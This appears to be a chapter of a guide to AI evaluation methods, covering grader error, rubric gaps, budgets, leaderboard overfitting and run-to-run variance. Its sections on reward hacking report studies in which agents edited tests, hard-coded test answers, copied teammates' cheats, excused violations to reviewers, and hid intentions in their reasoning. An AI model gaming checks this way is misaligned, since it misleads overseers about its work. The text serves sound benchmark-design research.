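The simplest measure of a grader is the share of its verdicts that are right. *EvaLearn* reports that GPT-4o's verdicts were right more than 95% of the time for every task type. To measure this, people checked its verdicts on answers to each problem from three randomly chosen models.

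A grader's accuracy figure combines two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a bad answer that the grader accepts, and a *false fail* is a good answer that it rejects. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are good and the grader judges 95 correctly. If all five errors are false passes, it accepts 7% of the bad answers. If all five are false fails, it rejects 17% of the good ones. *EvaLearn* doesn't report the two rates separately.

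Accuracy can also look high simply because most verdicts are the same. HealthBench comes with 60,896 judgments by physicians, who marked the criterion as met in 77% of them. A grader that always answered "met" would therefore agree with the physicians 77% of the time. HealthBench uses *macro F1* to avoid this problem. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × (times both gave the verdict) / (times the grader gave it + times the physician gave it)

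Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The grader that always answers "met" has F1 scores of 0.87 and 0, so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

HealthBench reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, 55% to 75% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives the model's score as 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 responses and got 0.707.

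That parity partly reflects disagreement among the physicians, who differed on 22.5% of the cases that several of them judged. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other, yet their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235 out of 1. An average over hundreds of answers may still be reliable, but the score of a single answer isn't. In a smaller check on English cases, the model graders also fell somewhat short of the physicians, at about 0.67 compared with 0.73.

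Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the disagreement. Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

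The two benchmarks involve different kinds of grading, so *EvaLearn*'s 95% is not directly comparable with these much lower figures. Every *EvaLearn* problem has a reference answer, and graders mostly use its rubrics to check whether the response reaches that answer, whereas many of HealthBench's criteria require a judgment about what a good response should contain. *EvaLearn*'s checkers also reviewed verdicts that GPT-4o had already given, and people may be more likely to accept a verdict than to reach it themselves.

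### Errors that the rubric doesn't cover

Even a grader that applies every criterion perfectly can pass a dangerous answer if no criterion covers the mistake. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical answers written by OpenAI's o3. Another model inserted one error into each answer, from a list of 13 types that includes wrong doses and missed warnings about drug combinations. The same grader then scored both versions against the same rubric. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of 117 pairs judged that about 80% of the errors would change a diagnosis or treatment.

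The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. The researchers report a paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, with ties counting as half. A rubric that always scored the original higher would get 1, and random scoring would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599. A newer version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, was close to 0.5, perhaps because its rubrics average about two criteria per question instead of eleven. Changing the grader made little difference, since ties were also the most common result when two other models did the grading.

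Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, although reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. Someone writing a rubric can predict that an answer should recommend seeing a doctor, but can't list every wrong number that might appear.

Farrow and colleagues also tried searching for evidence on each claim in an answer. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody had checked the original answers, but the method flags too many answers to be used alone to decide which ones pass.

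### Graders that favor some answers

A model grader may rate an answer higher because it is longer, appears first, or comes from the grader's own model family. The order effect arises mainly in pairwise grading, and testers can detect it by grading each pair again in the opposite order.

Rubrics seem to protect somewhat against padding. Farrow and colleagues cite a study of HealthBench in which reversing the meaning of sentences strongly changed scores, while adding irrelevant text changed them far less.

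When the grader and a tested model come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* checks for family bias by also reporting that model's rank under a second grader. Yen and colleagues could have done the same in their main comparison on AdvancedIF, where Sonnet 4.6 graded all the attempts, including its own. Sonnet 4.6 came last under Pass@5, so it can't have favored itself by much, but only a second grader could rule out a smaller bias.

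Changing the grader can change the results even when model family plays no part. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared the grades that its usual grader and GPT-5.1 gave to the same 11 models. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every model. The ranking stayed broadly similar, but some models changed places.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found larger differences in how well a grader judges different models. He used questions with known answers, so he could measure the grader's errors directly with

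J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader whose verdicts contain no information has a J of 0. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 when grading Gemma 3 12B, an older model from its own family. The unrelated Mistral Large showed the same pattern, with 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, so the gap apparently came from something that made Gemma 3's biology answers hard to judge rather than from family bias. The differences were much smaller on mathematics.

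### Grader errors over repeated attempts

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 3% of bad answers. On a single-question benchmark, this adds at most 3 points to a score. Under Seq@K, the run stops at the first pass, so each bad attempt adds another chance of a false success, as it does under Pass@K. The probability of a false success is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1%, after five bad attempts and 26.3% after ten.

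These errors help weak systems most. The table compares a system that never succeeds with one that has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, assuming the grader never fails a correct answer.

| Result after up to five attempts | Never succeeds | 20% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a perfect grader | 0% | 67.2% |
| Score with 3% false passes | 14.1% | 71.9% |
| Problems actually solved in those runs | 0% | 64.2% |

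The gap between the systems shrinks from 67 points to 58. The better system also solves fewer problems than it would with a perfect grader, because some of its runs end when the grader passes a wrong answer, before the system reaches a correct one.

The calculation assumes that the grader's errors are independent. If a model resubmits almost the same answer, the grader will probably reject it again, and the risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Feedback can make the risk grow faster. Each revision moves the answer toward what the grader rewards, so later attempts may contain more of the mistakes the grader misses, even if the model isn't trying to exploit it.

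A second grader can check any answer that the first one passes. If its errors were independent of the first grader's and equally rare, false successes over five attempts would fall from 14.1% to under 0.5%. However, two graders using the same rubric will both miss whatever the rubric misses, so a person or a search for evidence would be a better second check. Adding a second check also increases the number of good answers rejected.

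False fails send a system to repair work that is already correct. If an answer must meet every criterion to pass, false fails can be common even when the grader is very accurate. With 18 criteria, a grader that wrongly fails 1% of the criteria an answer meets will reject 16.5% of perfect answers. Software can also cause false fails. In *ClinConsensus*, a criterion counts as not met if the software can't parse the grader's reply.

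After a false fail, the best response is often to submit the same answer again, which looks like ignoring the feedback. A model that changes its answer in response to the feedback may introduce an error. Under Seq@K, a false fail uses up one attempt if the system recovers. If it happens on the last attempt, the system fails the whole problem.

### Correcting for known error rates

If testers know how often a grader makes each error, they can estimate the true pass rate:

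true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. In its example, the grader passes 30% of bad answers and 90% of good ones. If it passes 60% of a system's answers, the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%.

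With this grader, raw scores are too high for systems with true rates below 75% and too low for systems with true rates above it. Differences between systems are also smaller in the raw scores. Two systems with true rates of 40% and 60% would score 54% and 66%.

To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of answers that the model has also graded, which adds uncertainty. Suppose this grader passes half of a system's answers, and people have labeled 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval for the true rate extends more than 10 percentage points in each direction, even if the test has unlimited questions.

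The correction fails in two situations, one of which is when the grader's J is near zero. J is the denominator of the formula, so a small error in estimating it can then change the result enormously. Mistral Large's J for Gemma 3's biology answers was 0.09, with an interval that included zero, so no formula could recover much information from its verdicts.

The correction also fails if testers measure the grader's error rates on one system and apply them to another for which those rates differ. Suppose two systems are both right half the time, but the second writes more persuasively, so the grader passes 40% of its bad answers instead of 30%. The raw scores are 60% and 65%. Correcting both with the first system's error rates gives 50% and 58%, so the false lead grows from 5 points to 8. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded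 a tie. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of questions changes, but only if the grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system. He also tested PPI++, which makes an estimate from people's verdicts on a sample of each system's answers, then refines it using the model grader's verdicts on the full test. Its estimates were much more stable in his simulations, but it requires new human labels for every system.

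The same assumption can fail within a single system during a sequence. Error rates measured on first attempts may not apply to a fourth attempt that the system has revised to satisfy the grader. The rates also have to describe whole runs. A tester who enters a per-attempt false-pass rate of 3% into the formula for a Seq@5 score will correct the score far too little, because five bad attempts produce a false success 14.1% of the time. The safest approach is to have people label the final answers from a sample of complete runs.

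### Tasks with no maximum score

Some problems have answers that can be scored, but nobody knows the best possible score. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 such problems from contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In one, the AI system writes a program to choose a set of deliveries and plan a short route that visits each pickup point before its drop-off. Nobody knows the shortest possible route, but the system can repeatedly test and improve its program.

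Route lengths can't be averaged with the results of other problems, so ALE-Bench converts each result into a rank among the original contestants. It then turns the rank into a *performance* score, usually between 0 and 3500. Once a system beats every contestant, though, it can't raise its rank by finding a shorter route.

AtCoder also gives contestants an overall rating, which rewards their best results and hardly penalizes bad ones. After four hours of revision per problem, OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% of people by rating but only the top 22.3% by average performance. It reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5% of the problems, compared with 56.2% for people with similar ratings. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AI systems by average performance.

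Other benchmarks measure progress from a starting point to a reference. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, uses a score like normalized gain: the improvement over a baseline divided by the gap between that baseline and an estimated ceiling. The score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Suppose an agent cuts the running time of the company's invoice job from 100 seconds to 60. If the reference is a colleague's version that takes 50 seconds, the agent gets 80%. If it is the best known version, which takes 20 seconds, the agent gets 50%. *OWE-Bench* warns that its ceilings come from different kinds of evidence and that some may be out of reach, so its scores allow only rough comparisons of the remaining room for improvement.

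Capping scores at 100% also hides any result better than the reference. *AIM* (2026), a study of research agents, gives half the marks for matching a human-written solution and the other half for beating it. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), random choice scores 0, the best statistical method scores 1, and scores have no upper limit.

A benchmark also needs a rule for which result counts. Scoring the best result a system produced gives the system credit for an answer it might not have recognized as its best. *OWE-Bench* instead scores the version the agent chooses to submit. If measurements are noisy, the best of a hundred trials also looks better than it is, because its score is partly luck. ALE-Bench reduces this problem in its longer contests by rescoring the final program on a new, larger set of hidden cases.

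### How the budget can reverse a comparison

Suppose two agents each get five tries to speed up the invoice job. The table shows the best improvement each has found so far.

| Tries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| Agent B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 36% |

Agent A wins with any budget up to four tries, and agent B wins with five. The average over all five tries, a simple version of the area under the curve, favors A because it rewards early progress.

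RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, found this kind of reversal between AI and people. Its tasks are open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster on graphics processors. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with a budget of two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI with a total of 32 hours across separate attempts. *PaperBench* (2025), in which agents reproduce published AI research, found a similar pattern. OpenAI's o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. Both results are far out of date as measures of AI, but a test that stopped after two hours would not have shown the reversal.

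METR later included RE-Bench tasks in its time horizon calculations, which require each run to be marked as a pass or a fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR set the pass mark at the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. Some of those experts would therefore have failed, and a score far above the mark counts the same as one that barely reaches it.

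The budget can also change which of two models leads. In *SciDesignBench* (2026), where models design things such as molecules and a simulator tests the designs, Sonnet 4.5 led with one turn and Opus 4.6 led with twenty. On ALE-Bench, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly tied with a single solution, at 769 to 760, but DeepSeek-R1 was ahead after four hours of revision.

ALE-Bench's comparison with people depends on time too. The models had four hours for every problem, while people had one to two weeks in the long contests. Models did worse in those contests, perhaps partly because they had less time. But o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs in four hours, which no person could do. Giving people and models the same number of hours or tries therefore wouldn't put them on equal terms. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) limits its ALE-Bench runs by cost instead.

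An agent's apparent strengths can also change with its time budget. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new training tasks based on existing ones. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with three hours. It did best on tasks based on office automation when it had 45 minutes, but did better on scientific tasks than on those when it had three hours.

LEAPBench, from the data company Pareto, scores a model's progress over repeated attempts as well as its final result. It has 55 tasks, 45 of them in biology, such as finding the best conditions for growing cells. A model proposes a design, receives a score, and tries again, up to 30 times. Pareto's *Introducing LEAPBench* reports that the top model changed on 53% of the biology tasks when models were ranked by the area under the curve of their best score so far instead of by their final result. *LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and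 colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model changed on 25 of the 55 tasks.

On many of those tasks, the two winners finished within 1% of each other, so the final ranking depended on tiny differences. But the winner by area typically reached its best result after 7 tries, compared with 15 for the winner by final result. That speed matters far more than a 1% improvement to a laboratory that pays for every experiment.

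Pareto also compared the models with GP-UCB, a standard statistical method that uses no knowledge of biology. When the models were given only unlabeled numbers, as GP-UCB was, none beat it reliably. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on 64% of tasks, which was not statistically significant. On the biology tasks, telling the models what the numbers meant hurt more often than it helped, because they kept returning to settings common in published research even when other settings scored higher. The scores come from a statistical model fitted to published experiments. That statistical model may be wrong where few experiments exist, so a system could lose points for a design that would work in a real laboratory.

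## Learning the test instead of the task

A system that submits thirty designs to an imperfect scorer can find designs that score well only because the scorer is wrong. Feedback makes this easier, since the system can learn about the scorer as well as the task from each result. If the new programmer hears which invoices failed a check, she may learn how dates work, or only which invoices get checked. Developers face the same problem when they test successive versions of a system on the same benchmark.

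### How a reused test set misleads

Using earlier results to decide what to try next on the same data can lead to *adaptive overfitting*, in which the choices come to fit chance patterns in that data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip, so there was nothing to learn. They used half the cases as a training set and half as a *holdout set*, which analysts reserve for checking a finished model.

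A simulated analyst kept the measurements that seemed to correlate with the label in both halves of the data and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. On the holdout set, the rule appeared to be over 63% accurate. Its true accuracy was 50%, because the labels were coin flips. The holdout set gave a false result because the analyst had already used it to choose the measurements.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each check. If a rule scores about the same on the training and holdout halves, the analyst sees only the training score. If the scores differ, the analyst sees the holdout score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. This method makes the reported scores less precise. In their experiment, the reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points.

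### The Ladder, step by step

On Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, participants submit predicted labels for a set of cases and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a participant could climb such a leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. The participant submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and labels each case by majority vote among them.

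Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 cases with two possible labels. Random submissions score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/4,000), or 0.8 points. About half score above 50%, and those average 50.6%. Each one therefore matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. If the participant keeps m submissions, the vote's expected score is roughly

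Φ(2 × 0.0063 × √m)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Random submissions | Kept | Vote's score on the leaderboard | Vote's score on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 100 | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 500 | 61% | 50% |
| 5,000 | about 2,500 | 74% | 50% |

The Ladder is a leaderboard that reveals less. For each submission, it works as follows:

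1. The software scores the submission on the hidden labels.
2. It compares this score with the best one the participant has been shown so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, the software rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step and displays it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it displays the old best again.

Here are five random submissions with a step of one point:

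| Submission | Ordinary leaderboard | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 49.6% | 50% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 51% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 51% |
| 5 | 51.7% | 51% |

The ordinary leaderboard shows the participant which submissions to keep (1, 3, 4 and 5), while the Ladder shows only that the third beat the first. The Ladder's display will next change when a submission scores above 52%. A random submission does this about once in 175 tries, and scores above 53% about once in 13,500. After 1,000 random submissions, the Ladder would therefore usually display 52%, while the vote would have reached 61% on the ordinary leaderboard.

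Blum and Hardt prove that this protection holds against any strategy. With k submissions and n cases, the ordinary leaderboard's error under the voting attack grows with √(k/n), while the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but the Ladder's bound by only 1.26.

They also tried a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the trial mainly suggests that the Ladder does no harm when it isn't needed. One weakness of the Ladder is that a participant can open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed for a given accuracy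 grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Reused test sets have stayed more reliable than the theory suggests they might. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes two studies from 2019. In one, researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. The other found little overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions.

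Bertran and colleagues tested AI research agents on eight datasets. Some agents received a numerical score for each model they built, while others learned only whether it beat their previous best. The second group did at least as well as the first on unseen data for all eight datasets. The agents clearly overfit only when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints in those runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

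These validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. Many benchmarks for task sequences have a few dozen tasks, so chance affects their scores much more, and the results are less reassuring for them.

Overfitting can also lead a system to accept changes that don't help, without doing much damage overall. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model revise a classification program over 200 rounds, using the same 2,000 test cases throughout. Depending on the rule for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 unseen cases. The simplest rule, which kept whichever change scored best, still produced a real improvement of 7.04 points, and the reused test overstated it by only 0.43 points. This overfitting matters little to a developer who cares about the final program, but a log of every accepted change would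 include many that did not improve it.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

An agent that can read and edit files has more direct ways to raise its score than picking lucky submissions. It can change the tests or write code that recognizes them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it is hard to measure because a passing score looks the same whether or not the agent solved the task.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests for 349 software tasks from SWE-bench and 103 programming problems from LiveCodeBench so that the tests contradicted the instructions. In the one-off version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, a function that should count 2 integers has to return 3. In the conflicting version, two tests require different results from the same call. The agents could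 read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to modify them and to stop and report any faulty ones. Any pass therefore meant the agent had cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others counted how often a function had been called and returned a different answer the second time. In one task, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

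Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. A higher score after feedback can therefore include additional cheating, although these figures don't show how much, because agents may cheat less when an honest solution exists.

Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the harder SWE-bench problems. Letting GPT-5 end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a person worked better, reducing the rate from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

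An agent can fit the tests without breaking a rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to search for an efficient sorting procedure. It wrote out the best known one, which was already public, and received full marks.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in 30 larger programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests used the features in combination. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

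Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" too broadly when they apply it to the whole difference, because a program whose features work separately but fail together may just have bugs. Some agents did cheat, though, including one that wrote a 2,900-line program that looked up the test inputs in a table instead of compiling them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also learn from each other to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using programming problems with a faulty test like those in *ImpossibleBench*. The instructions forbade cheating. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that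 saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this helped only partly, as 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Agents may take a cheat's acceptance as permission to cheat. Alternatively, correct code always failed the faulty test, so agents may copy a teammate's cheat because it is the only working example. The cheating that followed rejections supports the second explanation, but agents copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted, so permission seems to matter too.

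Within a single conversation, the habit carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation history.

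Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Outside such experiments, METR (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation tried to learn how it was scored.

### Benchmarks that credit empty work

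Some benchmarks give points to agents that do nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such flaws. The first part of the checklist covers *task validity*, meaning that an agent can solve the task only if it has the skill in question. The second covers *outcome validity*, meaning that a passing grade indicates success. The third covers how the benchmark reports its results.

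They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. These are some of the problems they found:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and leaving the database unchanged counts as success | An agent that returns empty replies passes 38% of tasks |
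| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files, even though these are in a password-protected archive | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | Correctness is overstated by about 31 points |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

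The empty agent, which does nothing, beat an agent based on GPT-4o on the airline tasks. A benchmark can therefore reward the wrong behavior even when no system is trying to exploit it. Running an empty agent is an easy way to find this flaw. The OSWorld result shows that flaws can also lower scores, and a tester who looks only for cheating would miss those.

### What each defence prevents and what it costs

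Testers can use one set of tests for feedback and another for the final score, so that an agent gains nothing in the final score by fitting only the feedback tests. Seq@K lacks this protection when the feedback describes failures on the same tests that determine the score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) separates feedback from scoring by training models on a lenient grader's verdicts and using a strict grader only for auditing.

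The main drawback is the need for a second set of tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that sets aside part of each test suite and releases only the pass rate on it. Most of its suites have four to eight held-out cases, so a single case changes the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. Developers also have to keep the final grader out of the development process, because if they check its score after every change, it becomes another source of feedback.

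Hiding all the tests from the agent reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, since agents lost useful information about what the code should do. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code that recognized particular test cases. Hidden tests also can't stop an agent from recalling a published answer. Preventing this requires new problems, like ARC-AGI-3's private games, and writing them takes a lot of work.

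Starting each run in a fresh environment removes leftovers from earlier work, such as the correct answers that KernelBench left in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent could read them. Testers also have to block agents' access to the grader's files, which would have prevented the flaw in SWE-Lancer. Resetting everything takes time and computing, and a frozen copy of a website gradually goes out of date. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises against banning internet access when looking things up is part of the task, and suggests recording which sources the agent used. In a series of related problems, the tester has to reset the environment but keep the agent's memory, and Vaid's results suggest that this memory can also preserve a cheat.

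Limiting the precision of scores, as the Ladder does, protects a test set that developers reuse. It costs them the ability to see small improvements. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, reveals only whether it accepts a change, and it demands stronger evidence as the run continues. It accepted no false changes in their experiment and ended with almost the same real improvement as the simplest rule. By their formula, the smallest improvement it can reliably detect is

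√(2dL / n)

where n is the number of test cases, d is the share of cases on which the old and new versions get different results, and L grows with the number of rounds and accepted changes. Suppose there are 2,000 cases, eight candidates per round, a 5% error level, and a d of 10%. The smallest detectable improvement is then 2.7 points in the first round and 6.9 points in round 100 after five accepted changes. With only 100 cases, the two versions would differ on about ten, and REUSE would reject the new version in the first round even if it won all ten. Vague scores are also a poor fit for tests of how well a system uses detailed feedback, because they change the thing being tested.

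Reviewing transcripts can reveal cheating that the score doesn't show, but it is laborious, and automatic reviewers miss many cases. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. One agent wrote code that contradicted its instructions and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted the excuse. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends publishing agents' actions and screenshots with the scores so that outsiders can check them, although this also exposes the tasks to future models. Developers should also be careful about training on a reviewer's verdicts. Vaid cites research in which agents trained this way kept cheating but hid their intentions in their written reasoning.

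## How many runs a reliable score needs

Running the same test again can change an agent's score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. They changed nothing between runs, but each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who tests each version of an agent once could easily mistake a gap of that size for an improvement.

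Tiny differences early in a run can grow. In two runs on the same task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In one run, the model looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Both runs used temperature 0, which makes a model always pick its most likely next token and in theory removes the randomness.

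### Where the variation comes from

Chance enters a score in several ways, and running the same test again reduces only some of them.

| Source | Example | Do repeated runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The sequences happen to suit one system | No |
| Order of the problems | An easy problem comes first and reveals the shared rule | Only if the order changes between runs |
| The model | It tries a different fix | Yes |
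| The environment or simulated user | The customer mentions an order number early | Yes, unless it is a fixed habit of the simulator |
| The grader | It passes an answer that it would fail another time | Only its random errors |

Asawa and colleagues account for problem order in Continual Learning Bench by shuffling the problems within each stage, where the task allows it, for each of their five runs.

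If an agent runs each of n independent tasks K times, the variance of its average score is

(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance between tasks in the agent's true chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink W/K but leave B alone, while extra tasks shrink both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running every task twice cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

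Testers who ignore B can badly overstate their precision. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, and that figure would shrink with every extra run.

B matters only for claims that go beyond the tasks in the test. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents usually takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Their calculation includes only the variation between runs, so it applies only to comparing the agents on the 500 bugs in the test. A company that wants to know which agent will do better on its own bugs also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

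Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures. A lower temperature can also turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, according to Miller. If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature 0 makes it always right on some questions and always wrong on others. This triples the variance between tasks, and repeated runs can no longer help.

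### Why seven results in a sequence count as fewer

The formula above assumes that task results are independent, but results within a sequence tend to be correlated because one early misunderstanding can cause many later answers to be wrong.

Suppose a sequence has m results, each with variance s², and any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

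m·s² + m(m − 1)·r·s² = m·s² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Independent results would give only m·s². The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would carry the same information.

*EvaLearn* has 182 sequences of seven problems, or 1,274 results per model. It doesn't report the correlation between results in the same sequence. If that correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.3, or 2.8, and the 1,274 results give as much information as about 455 independent ones. At 50% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

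A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller found that the correct standard error on MGSM, a set of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, was 1.88 times the naive one. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

*EvaLearn* also uses each of its 648 problems about twice, in different sequences. A model that fails a problem in one sequence will probably fail it in the other. If those two results have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect rises to about 3.3 and the standard error to 2.5 points.

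Correlation between positions makes some metrics more precise. A sequence that is hard throughout lowers accuracy at all seven positions, so it barely changes the slope. If every pair of positions has a correlation of 0.3, the slope's standard error is 16% smaller than it would be with independent results. The gain also becomes more precise, because difficulty largely cancels out of it.

Testers don't need to guess r. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which comes straight from the results:

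SE = (1/N) × √(Σ_c D_c²)

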